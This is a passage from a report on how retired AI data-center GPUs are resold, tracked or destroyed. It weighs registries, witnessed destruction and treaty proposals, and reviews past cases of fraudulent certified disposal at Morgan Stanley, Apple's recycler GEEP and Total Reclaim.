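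Under a Norwegian scheme announced in September, one contractor, the recycling group NG Nordic, would collect, wipe, test and resell used GPUs from Fossefall, which is building AI data centers in the Nordic countries (Mehammer, 2026, *Fossefall og NG Nordic går sammen om brukte GPU-er*). Fossefall plans to spend at least $30 billion on GPUs in the coming years, so few of its chips will be ready for resale soon. The partners could add buyer checks and serial-number tracking before the scheme handles many chips, but they mentioned neither in their announcement.

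HPE's plant at Erskine in Scotland is the most established of these channels. *Inside HPE Erskine* (Martins, 2026) reports that it takes in 8,000 to 9,000 items a day, more than half of them lease returns. HPE presumably identifies each of those returns, since it has to know which customer returned what. Tracking is less promising for the items it sells, because about 90 percent of the plant's output goes wholesale. For those sales, HPE's records would show the dealer that bought an accelerator but not the company that ended up running it.

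All four businesses may do more in private than they advertise. American export law forbids sellers to complete a sale if they know the chips will leave the country illegally, and a careful seller of 9,600 A100s would ask a lawyer before shipping. But that duty depends on what the seller knows, and a seller can meet it without keeping a list of serial numbers that others could check.

### What one server is worth

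The Core 4 listing shows roughly what an owner gives up by shredding. Each of the cluster's 1,200 compute servers holds eight 40-gigabyte A100s, two AMD processors and a terabyte of ordinary memory.

| How the owner disposes of it | Value of one server | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it whole, as part of a cluster | $49,750 | Core 4's asking price in October 2026, divided by 1,200 |
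| Sells the main parts | About $22,200 | ServerNews' rough estimate, October 2026 |
| Sells only the eight A100s | $22,400 to $36,000 | Standard Mobile Company's price range, April 2026 |
| Sells it for scrap metal | At most about $650 | An assumed $5 per kilogram for 130 kilograms |

The asking price overstates the value of the server itself because it also covers 900 management servers, the racks and the network equipment. It is also the seller's opening price, and the listing invites offers. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) values the cluster's A100s at about $24 million, its processors at $3 million and its memory at $1.1 million. That works out to $2,500 per A100, or $20,000 for the eight in each server, plus about $2,200 for the server's processors and memory.

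The range of $2,800 to $4,500 per A100 comes from *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) by Standard Mobile Company, a used-hardware firm. Specialized dealers ask far more, about $7,800 for a refurbished 40-gigabyte A100, according to Laurent (2026) in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*. At that price, eight would cost more than Core 4's complete server. Laurent cautions that such asking prices vary with condition and form and don't establish a general market price.

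The scrap value is the least certain figure, since nobody seems to publish a price for scrapped accelerator servers. Five dollars a kilogram is probably generous for a machine that is largely steel and aluminum. Even if the metal were worth five times as much, selling the main parts would still bring in almost seven times more than selling the scrap.

Owners give up more money when they destroy newer chips. A retired H100 sells for $15,000 to $20,000, according to Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, an article for the disposal contractor HOBI, which earns money from resale. At those prices, the 64 H100s on the invented certificate would have been worth $960,000 to $1.28 million in working order. An owner who has them destroyed loses far more than the paperwork or an inspector's visit would cost. A dishonest worker could also pocket the difference between the resale and scrap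 values. That difference is even larger on China's black market, where A100 servers reached $82,000 in June, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

### Whether there will be enough buyers

The case for resale depends on continued demand for used chips. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doubted that demand would last in *AI Chip Lifespans*, published on the CITP Blog in December 2025. The post is about whether resale prices justify the lifespans companies assign to their chips for accounting, but it also matters for disposal, because chips that nobody wants are stored or shredded.

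Kshirsagar argued that the market for old chips is a fraction of the size of Nvidia's data center business, which brings in more than $115 billion a year. Most companies that use AI rent computing power and would have no use for a server. The few with the power, cooling and engineers to run a used H100 are largely the same companies that will be selling. Nvidia brings out a better chip every 12 to 18 months, so sellers have to find buyers for each batch of old chips before the next one arrives. As evidence, Kshirsagar cited the fall in H100 rental prices from more than $8 an hour to $2.10 by mid-December, when an A100 rented for $1.35.

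Prices then rose. By early September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month before, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Barkr's index of used-GPU prices, based partly on its own transactions, reached a record in March, 18 percent above its July 2024 level. Used B200s, a newer model, were selling for 158 percent of their launch price, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), an AI-written article based on figures from the pricing firm Silicon Data. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, so the firm is not a neutral observer of the used market.

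Kshirsagar also warned that old chips could become too expensive to run, even if they were free. At 2026 rents, they were far from that point. An H100's share of its server's power is about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus a few cents for cooling. In a data center that is short of power, rent per kilowatt is the better test. At Ornn's prices, an H100 server earned about $2.57 an hour per kilowatt. A B200 server, which draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, earned about $3.78, or roughly one and a half times as much. That is less than the multiples of old chips' revenue predicted in the note, and the operator would still have to buy the B200s.

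The note may still be right about later years. Much of the demand for old chips in 2026 came from buyers who couldn't get new ones. The resale market also hasn't yet faced the kind of supply Kshirsagar had in mind, because most of the accelerators bought since 2022 haven't reached it. High rents are part of the reason. At $3.28 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in almost $29,000 before costs, which is more than HOBI's resale price, so an owner with a paying customer has little reason to sell. If new chips become plentiful just as the large purchases of 2024 to 2026 come up for retirement, resale prices could fall quickly.

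Wear is a smaller problem, but it still matters to the buyer. If half of the roughly 9 percent of GPUs that fail each year fail for good, there is about a 69 percent chance that all eight modules in a server will last another year. Older chips could do better or worse. Buyers can keep spares, which are affordable at A100 prices. Testing also helps, and refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones, according to Hashrate Index. A refurbisher that tests a module will normally read its serial number too.

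Buyers of used accelerators can't be sure what warranty protection, if any, survives a resale, a question IntuitionLabs raises in its survey of used prices. They can allow for that risk in the price. But a warranty claim is also one of the few occasions on which a manufacturer sees a particular module again after selling it, so the manufacturer loses sight of failed modules once owners stop sending them back.

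### Where the custody record stops

A resold accelerator still exists, so its custody record should continue under the new holder's name. In practice, the original operator can usually follow that record only until the first sale. Daoud, who is otherwise enthusiastic about Google's program, notes that Google doesn't report how anyone tracks its resold components after they leave its hands. The same is probably true of most sellers, because their involvement with the chip ends with the sale. The next holder may keep excellent records, but the seller has no right to see them.

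Chips become harder to trace with every sale. Suppose the 9,600 A100s go through four transfers, from an operator to a contractor, then to a wholesaler, a broker and finally a user. If an investigator can recover the record of any one transfer for 90 percent of the chips, and the gaps are independent, the investigator would have complete records for only about 6,300. At 99 percent per transfer, nearly 400 chips would still have incomplete records, enough to fill almost 50 servers. The gaps would not mean that any chip had gone somewhere illegal, but they would make a smuggled one hard to identify.

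Sellers could do much to keep track of resold chips without giving up the resale value. A contract could require the buyer to report each further sale by serial number, or to offer the chips back to the seller first. A marketplace such as Compute Exchange is well placed to keep these records, since it already deals with both parties. But a buyer's promise is hard to enforce after the second or third sale, and a broker who makes a living from knowing who has chips will not want to reveal its customers.

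The owner can also keep a chip in use without selling it. When a hyperscaler moves old accelerators to lighter work, or CoreWeave rents out A100s until 2029, the chips stay in one company's data centers and asset database. This provides most of the benefit of reuse and keeps the custody record intact, although it can be unclear who is using a rented chip remotely. But it only postpones the choice between resale and destruction, and an owner short of power or space may not want to wait.

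Resale also makes it less likely that a chip's final owner will document its disposal. A startup that bought one used server may lack the asset database, certified contractor and auditors that a hyperscaler has, and it may leave a failed module in a drawer or hand it to a local scrap dealer. If such a company buys eight A100s in 2027 and throws out the last of them in 2031, the operator that first retired them will probably never learn that it can close its records for those chips.

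## The case for destruction witnessed by inspectors and entered in a registry

Some AI policy researchers want a government or an international body to keep a register of accelerators, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium, and to remove a chip from it only after an independent witness has watched the chip's destruction. Some of them want the register to help enforce export controls. Others hope that governments will one day agree to limit the training of very powerful AI models, and doubt that anyone could police such an agreement without knowing where the chips are.

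A country, like a single operator, could hide chips by falsely reporting them destroyed. Suppose a country declares 1 million accelerators, buys 400,000 more over three years, and then declares 1.1 million, saying it shredded the other 300,000. Inspectors can compare the purchases with the manufacturers' sales records and visit the data centers to check the 1.1 million. They can't recount 300,000 chips that have been shredded and smelted. If 30,000 of those chips are actually running at a secret site, that site has almost twice as many accelerators as Meta used to train Llama 3.

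Intelligence agencies might find a large covert data center. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Satellites would therefore be unlikely to catch a contractor's employee who steals 50 chips, or a broker who collects 500 from several plants. The custody record offers the best chance of catching either of them.

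### Inspectors at the shredder

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how countries could verify each other's chip counts with methods borrowed from nuclear treaties. Each country would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organization. Chips of data center quality would be allowed in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities and elimination facilities, which permanently destroy chips, and in transit between these sites for a limited time.

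A cheater could remove chips from an elimination facility and report them as melted. Baker proposes that inspectors be present while staff carry out a specified destruction procedure, and that the facility also have unattended surveillance equipment. The equipment would record what leaves the building when inspectors are away. Inspectors could check details that a camera might not show, such as whether a board still had its chip package attached when it went into the shredder.

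Other checks would cover the journey to the plant. Trucks would carry GPS devices and video cameras. At data centers and storage sites, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. An operator might say that the chips had just left for the shredder, so Baker suggests that each site hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them.

Baker's alternative to witnessed destruction is a compulsory storage period, long enough that the chips are unusable or obsolete by the time the plant destroys them. Faking the destruction would then do little harm. But someone would have to decide how long to store the chips, and CoreWeave has a customer for A100s nine years after their launch. A million stored A100s would be worth about $2.5 billion at ServerNews' price of $2,500 each, so the warehouse would need good guards. A government that left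 the agreement could also start using the stored chips again.

Baker presents this as an illustration, not a policy recommendation. It shows that most of the methods have worked in nuclear arms control, where inspectors have long experience with them, but not how well they would work in a plant that shreds thousands of nearly identical boards a day.

### A draft treaty in which broken chips still count

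The MIRI draft turns similar ideas into legal text. MIRI argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and under the draft the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent its development. Article V requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days. Before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, the country must give the coalition's technical body at least 14 days' notice. The body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.

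Under this system, broken, surplus and other decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged for certification of their destruction. Countries may not destroy AI chips without oversight. The plant that destroys them must use an approved method, and the technical body receives a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell components from retired chips unless the body expressly allows it.

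Article V reverses the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary asset database, an engineer can mark a module as dead and nobody looks at it again, although it may need only a new power component. Under Article V, a dead H100 counts toward a country's total just as a working one does, so the country has a reason to have it properly destroyed.

For the hypothetical lot of 64 H100s, the modules' serial numbers would already be in the register when the owner gave notice of the move to the shredding plant. The truck would leave at least two weeks later, with approval, and an inspector might watch the loading. Staff at the plant would then shred the modules under oversight. The resulting certificate would be better evidence than the contractor's own because the serial numbers would come from a register that the contractor didn't write, and someone independent of the contractor and the owner would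 have overseen the work. The inspector would still need a way to tell that the boards going into the shredder were the ones in the register.

The rules would complicate routine repairs. If about 4.5 percent of accelerators fail permanently each year, a data center with 100,000 of them loses 4,500 a year, or about 12 a day. Under Article V, each warranty return would count as a transfer and need its own notice and approval, so operators would probably have to ship failed modules in monthly batches of about 375. The manufacturer's repair center would also need inspectors.

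Small owners are a harder problem. The register lists only chips in groups above the 16-H100 limit, but the rule on destruction applies to all AI chips. A university that throws out a server with eight A100s would break the rule, yet the register might have no entry to close for those chips. The draft leaves the details of destruction, including which methods count, to an annex that nobody has written.

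Destruction could also be a penalty. According to notes to an earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gathering chips in a few places would make it easier for other countries to destroy them if their owner persistently violated the treaty. The later draft refers to disabling the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not yet exist.

### Registries and the bills before Congress

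A government can keep a registry without a treaty. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security, proposed that the US Commerce Department keep a registry of exported AI chips. Owners would have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks the department would choose chips at random and have their owners submit them for inspection, possibly by mail. The program would cost about $11 million a year.

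This plan has a loophole because an owner can't mail in a chip that it has reported as destroyed, so the report removes the chip from future checks. If a smuggler sent 10,000 chips to China and reported nothing, the department would probably ask for at least one of them within six months. If the smuggler reported all 10,000 as shredded, the department would never ask for any of them. A registry without witnessed destruction therefore gives smugglers a reason to fake disposals. The department could close the loophole by accepting reports of destruction only from an inspector or an approved plant.

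Later proposals mention the end of a chip's life but say little about how to check it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would combine a registry of owners and locations with physical inspections, and they think countries could set up the registry in less than a year. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want each chip to have a cryptographic identifier from manufacture, and a central database to record every chip's owners, transfers and uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a registry that follows chips "from fabrication to deployment to destruction" and thinks it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

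| Proposal | Chips covered | What happens at the end of a chip's life |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Exported chips under US controls | Owner reports the chip as destroyed or lost |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | High-performance chips, from manufacture | No separate step |
| Scher and colleagues | Register lists groups above 16 H100s | Overseen destruction, with a certificate to the coalition |
| Ansari | State-of-the-art chips, from fabrication | Registry extends to destruction, with no procedure for checking it |

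*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces the idea of mandatory reports on "possession, transfer, and decommissioning" to the CNAS paper. But decommissioning is broader than destruction. Under the CNAS rules, an owner would have nothing to report about a retired chip in a storeroom.

It is not clear that any law in force in December 2026 requires American owners to report disposals to the government. The best-known pending bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senators are considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed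 a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a package of tighter chip restrictions (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act's main provisions cover the location of exported chips, not their disposal. The 2025 text, published by the House China Select Committee, requires export license holders to promptly report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than its licensed location. The committee's March 2026 text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the text, the department could choose location signals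 from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site, among other options. These rules would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

The Act could still make disposal records more important. A chip stops sending location signals whether it has been shredded or unplugged by a smuggler. If an auditor finds 936 accelerators where the license lists 1,000, the owner will probably account for the other 64 with a contractor's certificate. Congress would then be relying on certificates without having specified what they must prove. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill in early December, so they could add a rule on disposal.

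### Destroying chips by agreement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested a simpler deal between the United States and China, in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. An agreement that lets countries keep their chips but forbids some uses requires constant checks on what the chips are computing, whereas a destroyed chip needs to be checked only once. Greenblatt says a well-run comprehensive deal would probably be better because the chips could still be used for safety research and ordinary business.

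Each country would need to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number to within 5 percent, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. One reply was that a deep cut turns a small counting error into a large one. Suppose the count misses 5 of every 100 chips in a country, and the country destroys 90 percent of the other 95. It would have 14.5 chips left, made up of 9.5 counted and 5 uncounted, which is 45 percent more than the 10 the agreement intended.

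| Share of counted chips destroyed | Intended to remain, per 100 | Remaining if 5 are uncounted | Remaining if 20 are uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 81 | 84 |
| 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 14.5 | 28 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.95 | 20.8 |

Faked destruction has the same effect as an incomplete count. If the count is complete but 5 percent of the 90 chips that should have been shredded survive, 4.5 extra chips remain, and the total is again 14.5. Inspectors at the shredder can prevent faked destruction but not an incomplete count.

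The reply also questioned whether a 5 percent margin is realistic. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differed by 50 percent. If the higher estimate was correct and 50 percent above the lower one, a treaty based on the lower one would have missed a third of Huawei's chips that year. China and the United States might also distrust production records from each other's chipmakers. Greenblatt answers that both governments should start work on the count now, while companies still keep normal records and few have a reason to hide chips.

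A one-time cut in the number of chips wouldn't last long without limits on production. If factories make 50 new chips a year for every 100 that existed before the deal, a country that cut its stock from 100 to 10 would be back at 100 in less than two years. That time might be very valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but governments would have to decide in advance how to use it.

### What the missile treaties show

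The United States and the Soviet Union have already destroyed weapons under each other's supervision. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, according to Baker. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) then limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged data on where their weapons were and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. In 2001 the State Department announced that they had met the final limits.

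Rivals who deeply distrust each other can agree to destroy valuable equipment and check that it happens. But missiles and bombers are much easier to count than chips. The United States cut up old B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open, where Russian satellites could photograph them, but no satellite can identify a crushed H100. Chips are also far more numerous. xAI's cluster near Memphis alone has more than 75 times as many GPUs as the INF Treaty had missiles to eliminate.

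START also concentrated on missiles, launchers and bombers, and did not require either side to dismantle warheads, which are smaller and more secret. That worked because a warhead is of limited use without something to deliver it. A data center's large parts, such as buildings, transformers and cooling equipment, are ordinary and replaceable, but its accelerators are hard to get, and each is small enough for a thief to carry in a backpack.

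Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors stayed at destruction plants while countries destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, much of it in shells and other small containers. This took over two decades, partly because the agents were dangerous to handle. Circuit boards are much safer to handle.

The missile treaties also ran into two difficulties that would apply to chips. First, in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. A chip treaty would similarly have to specify which parts of a module must be destroyed. Second, inspectors watched the old missiles being destroyed, but this did not protect against new ones. Russia later developed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States did not accuse it of doing so until about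 five years after development began.

### Lost value, cost, secrecy and the first count

At HOBI's resale prices, shredding a million working H100s would destroy equipment worth $15 billion to $20 billion. One critic of the START comparison objected that even very old GPUs can do useful work, whereas surplus warheads have no civilian use except as a source of uranium for power plants. This objection applies only partly to the registry proposals, because an owner can keep running an old accelerator or sell it, as long as the register tracks it, and needs a witness only at the end of the chip's life. Article V is stricter, because its ban on unauthorized salvage would stop a refurbisher from repairing one module with parts from another. The objection applies fully to Greenblatt's proposal, since its purpose is to give up computing power.

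The cost of inspectors looks manageable at large plants. CNAS puts the full cost of a government employee in its program at about $300,000 a year, or $1,500 a day over 200 working days. If one inspector watches a single lot of 64 modules each day, that is about $23 a module. At that rate, witnessing the destruction of a million modules in a year would take 78 inspectors and cost $23 million, excluding travel. Only five inspectors would be needed if each could watch 1,000 modules a day.

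Inspecting small, scattered disposals would cost much more per chip than inspecting large ones. An inspector who spends a day watching a startup scrap eight A100s costs almost $190 a chip, plus travel. It would make more sense for small owners to send their chips to a few approved plants, where an inspector could watch many lots together. Baker roughly estimates that AI chip inspections in general would cost less than ten times as much as nuclear inspections. That leaves a wide range, and no government has tested the estimate.

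Companies have good reasons to resist inspectors and registers. A register would reveal how many accelerators each company has, which even Meta's investors have to estimate. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body would hold that information, and China would have a seat on the council overseeing that body. An American registry of the kind CNAS proposed would go only to the Commerce Department. Companies that design their own chips might also worry that an inspector would study the chips or take a piece.

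Baker answers that governments accepted similar intrusions in nuclear arms control, such as disclosing where their weapons were. Baker's optimism about data centers depends on better methods for inspecting chips without exposing their work. A shredding plant is easier to inspect because an unplugged accelerator no longer holds anyone's model. The inspector needs to identify the module and see it destroyed. The plant could keep everyone else away from the fragments.

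A register can't track chips that were never entered in it, and this objection has the least satisfying answer. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of them. They suggest that governments could find many of these chips with help from the few companies that made them, and could encourage whistleblowers to report others. New chips are easier to register because they come from fewer than 20 factories.

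Adding registered chips lowers the unregistered share without accounting for the chips already missing. Suppose a country has a million accelerators, 50,000 of them unregistered, and adds a million registered ones a year. After three years the unregistered share has fallen from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, but all 50,000 could still be running. Countries could therefore begin with shallow cuts, where a 5 percent error matters less, and make deeper ones as the count improves. START's reductions took seven years. For chips already in use, a new registry would have to start with owners' current asset databases and sales records, including their mistakes.

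## Whether certified disposal has done what its papers said

Outsiders seldom learn how many mistakes disposal records contain, because hardly anyone checks a contractor's signed paperwork against the equipment. In a few cases a regulator, a prosecutor or a suspicious owner did check, and left a detailed public account. Those cases involved disks, phones and computer screens, not accelerators. They became public because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often disposal fails, but they are better evidence of how it fails and who notices.

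### Morgan Stanley's two data centers

The closest case to AI hardware began in 2016, when Morgan Stanley's brokerage business decommissioned data centers in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio, using a moving company with no experience of destroying data. According to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the contract said that the movers would collect the equipment and a specialist firm would wipe and resell it. Morgan Stanley would get 60 to 70 percent of the proceeds, a report on what became of the devices, and certificates of destruction for any the specialist destroyed.

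The arrangement worked for a short time. The specialist logged the devices in a database that Morgan Stanley could open at any time, and issued certificates for what it destroyed. Then the moving company dropped the specialist and began selling the equipment to a firm Morgan Stanley had never vetted. The new firm believed the disks had already been wiped. It signed "certificates of indemnification", which confirmed only that it had taken possession of the equipment and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company emailed these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and charged for wiping that nobody had done.

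Morgan Stanley could have noticed, because new entries in the database stopped, the forwarded certificates were on an unfamiliar company's letterhead, and no resale money arrived. But nobody at the firm was monitoring the database or reading the certificates, and the SEC found no sign that anyone had asked for the money. In May 2017 Morgan Stanley lowered its risk rating for the moving company from moderate to low.

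Morgan Stanley found out that October from an IT consultant in Oklahoma, who had bought some of the disks in an online auction and could read the data on them. The moving company had handled about 4,900 devices, including roughly 1,000 hard drives. In 2021 Morgan Stanley recovered 14 more drives from another buyer, and 13 of them held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal data. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in September 2022. Morgan Stanley's only evidence that anyone destroyed the 8,000 backup tapes is an email from the unvetted firm, which said it had sent them for incineration but gave a different lot number from the one Morgan Stanley had asked about.

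The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million. The OCC (2020) faulted them for failing to properly assess the risk of subcontracting, monitor the vendor or keep an inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC added $35 million, and a settlement with customers required the company to pay another $68.2 million, according to *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps*. The three amounts total about $163 million. Morgan Stanley settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, and denied wrongdoing in the customers' case, S&P Global reports.

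Defenders of certified contractors could fairly cite this case as support. The failure began when a mover with no expertise stopped using the specialist, and the SEC did not accuse the specialist of reselling unwiped disks. An owner who insisted on a certified firm and dealt with it directly would probably have avoided the worst of the failure.

Smaller episodes in the same order are harder to blame on the choice of contractor. In early 2017 the moving company supplied a certificate for 61 servers from an office in Weehawken, New Jersey. Morgan Stanley's rules required the certificate to identify each of the 244 hard drives inside, so it asked for a new one. The serial numbers on the new certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's records. The drives no longer existed, so Morgan Stanley couldn't recheck the labels and had to ask the manufacturers. Each drive had more than one serial number,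 and the two companies had recorded different ones. The destruction was apparently genuine, but until the mismatch was explained, the paperwork looked the same as it would have if someone had swapped the drives.

Morgan Stanley also retired about 500 small storage devices from its branches in 2019, and in February 2020 it noticed that four were missing. In 2021 it inventoried every such device it had ever owned in its branches and found another 38 unaccounted for, which brought the known losses to 42. Morgan Stanley had not documented where the devices went, so they could go missing without any contractor cheating.

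### Apple's phones in China

Apple kept much better records. In November 2014 it hired GEEP Canada, a recycler in Barrie, Ontario, to destroy used devices within 45 days of receiving them and certify their destruction. Between January 2015 and December 2017 Apple sent GEEP 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 Apple Watches, and recorded their serial numbers. *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm, claiming it stole nearly 100,000 products* (Schwartz, 2020) reports that Apple later found about 18 percent of these devices active on cellular networks. Apple considered this an undercount because Wi-Fi-only devices would not show up.

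*The details on Apple's lawsuit against GEEP Canada* (Paben, 2020) uses court records to describe the suit Apple filed in January 2020. Apple alleged that employees moved devices to parts of the plant that the cameras did not cover, altered the books to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out labeled as copper bearings. GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for them. During a visit, Apple's auditors found two bins of intact watches in one of the areas without cameras.

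Apple said in its suit that the diverted devices weighed at least 11,766 pounds and that GEEP had confirmed this figure. That averages about 53 grams each for 100,000 devices, less than half the weight of the lightest iPhone of the period. More than 90 percent of the shipments were iPhones, so the confirmed weight probably covers only about half of the devices Apple found by serial number. Either the figure was a deliberately cautious minimum or many devices were missing from the weight records.

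GEEP did not dispute that someone had resold the devices. It blamed three "rogue employees", all of them managers, and said they had created or altered documents to hide the thefts from both the company and Apple. It said it had improved its security, dismissed the one manager who had not already resigned, and tried without success to buy the devices back. It also sued the three managers and the scrap dealer it said had bought the devices. Apple replied that people so senior could not have run the scheme unless the company's officers knew about it or were in a position to know.

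No court ruled on Apple's claim for about 31 million Canadian dollars. Apple had the case dismissed without costs in January 2025, a day before the suit's fifth anniversary. iDrop News' *Apple Drops Lawsuit Against Recycler That Resold iPhones Instead of Destroying Them*, relaying a Bloomberg report, explains that Ontario courts automatically end cases that haven't moved toward trial within five years. A former GEEP executive told Bloomberg that the affair had badly damaged the business because other customers stopped trusting it.

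If GEEP's version is true, the firm lost heavily and the employees kept the money, which fits what the industry says about its incentives. But the firm's own signature on a certificate then proved little, because the managers who controlled the destruction also controlled the evidence for it. Paben recounts a similar dispute in Phoenix, where Microsoft sued a recycler in 2015 over the resale of more than 70,000 Office key cards that the recycler was supposed to destroy. That recycler also suspected an employee. The companies settled in 2017 on undisclosed terms.

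### Total Reclaim

The owners of Total Reclaim, a Seattle company that was the largest electronics recycler in the American Northwest, ran the fraud themselves. They had signed a public pledge not to export hazardous electronic waste to developing countries, and made similar promises in contracts with customers such as the City of Seattle. The company was also the biggest participant in a Washington State program that paid recyclers to process old electronics and barred them from sending hazardous products overseas.

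From 2008 to 2015, Total Reclaim sent at least 8.3 million pounds (about 3,800 tonnes) of flat-screen monitors containing mercury to Hong Kong, where laborers smashed them apart without protection. The two owners hid this from customers and auditors by falsifying documents and storing the monitors at an undisclosed site before shipping them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*). Handling the monitors properly would have cost about $2.6 million. Prosecutors alleged that the company's Hong Kong buyer instead paid it more than $1 million, according to Resource Recycling's coverage of the sentencing papers.

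The Basel Action Network (BAN), the nonprofit behind the e-Stewards certification, exposed the scheme by hiding electronic trackers in monitors and leaving them for recycling. When BAN told the owners what it had found, they altered hundreds of shipping records. In November 2018, both owners pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in April 2019 a judge sentenced each to 28 months in prison. They agreed to pay $945,663 in restitution, roughly a quarter of what the company had saved and earned from the exports.

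Total Reclaim's case weakens the argument that a certified contractor has too much to lose by breaking the rules. The company held e-Stewards certification, usually considered the stricter of the two main recycling standards, until BAN suspended it. The Inquirer's *Future of Northwest e-recycler unclear after fraud sentences* reports that one owner's lawyer told the court that flat screens made up less than 3 percent of the company's business, and that the revenue hardly mattered beside the roughly $8 million the two owners had paid themselves. The lawyer meant this as a defense against the charge of greed, but it also means that the owners risked the whole company, year after year, for a small part of its income.

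### What the trackers found

The trackers that exposed Total Reclaim were part of a larger study. Between July 2014 and February 2016, BAN fitted 205 broken monitors and printers with GPS trackers and handed them in at public drop-off points across the United States. *Scam Recycling* (Hopson and Puckett, 2016) reports that 69 of the devices, or 34 percent, had left the country by September 2016. Hong Kong received 37 of them and mainland China 11.

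| Where BAN left the device | Trackers | Exported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recyclers | 152 | 61 | 40% |
| Charity shops and retailers | 53 | 8 | 15% |
| All | 205 | 69 | 34% |

The true number of exports could be higher, because the trackers worked for only about 98 days on average, and some may have run out of power or broken before they crossed a border. BAN linked 72 companies with websites to exports, and at least 18 of them were telling customers that they kept such waste in the country.

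Certification did not reliably prevent exports. R2 recyclers had a higher export rate than uncertified ones, and e-Stewards recyclers had the lowest. BAN also identified 27 companies that were the last in the United States to handle an exported device. Seventeen had no certification, nine had R2 and one had e-Stewards. BAN runs e-Stewards, so it had an interest in this comparison. The count of nine to one means little by itself, because a program with more members will usually have more exporters.

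With 152 devices, chance alone could move the 40 percent figure by about eight points either way. The choice of devices is a bigger problem when applying the figure to data centers. BAN picked types of equipment that it expected to be hazardous and costly to recycle. The export rate in its sample ranged from 18 percent for old cathode-ray monitors to 53 percent for flat screens. BAN also handed in the devices as a member of the public would, with no contract, serial-number list or right to audit. A cloud company retiring a thousand servers has far more control over its contractor.

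In *With trackers, BAN ignores its own advice* (2017), John Lingelbach, then executive director of R2's owner, SERI, objected to BAN naming companies on the basis of tracker data. He pointed out that a tracker shows where a device went but not who knew about it. BAN had cautioned in its own report that a company in a chain of exports might be an innocent victim of a dishonest buyer. After spending hundreds of hours investigating these chains, SERI staff concluded that most of the recyclers they looked into had weak procedures but did not intend the illegal exports or know about them.

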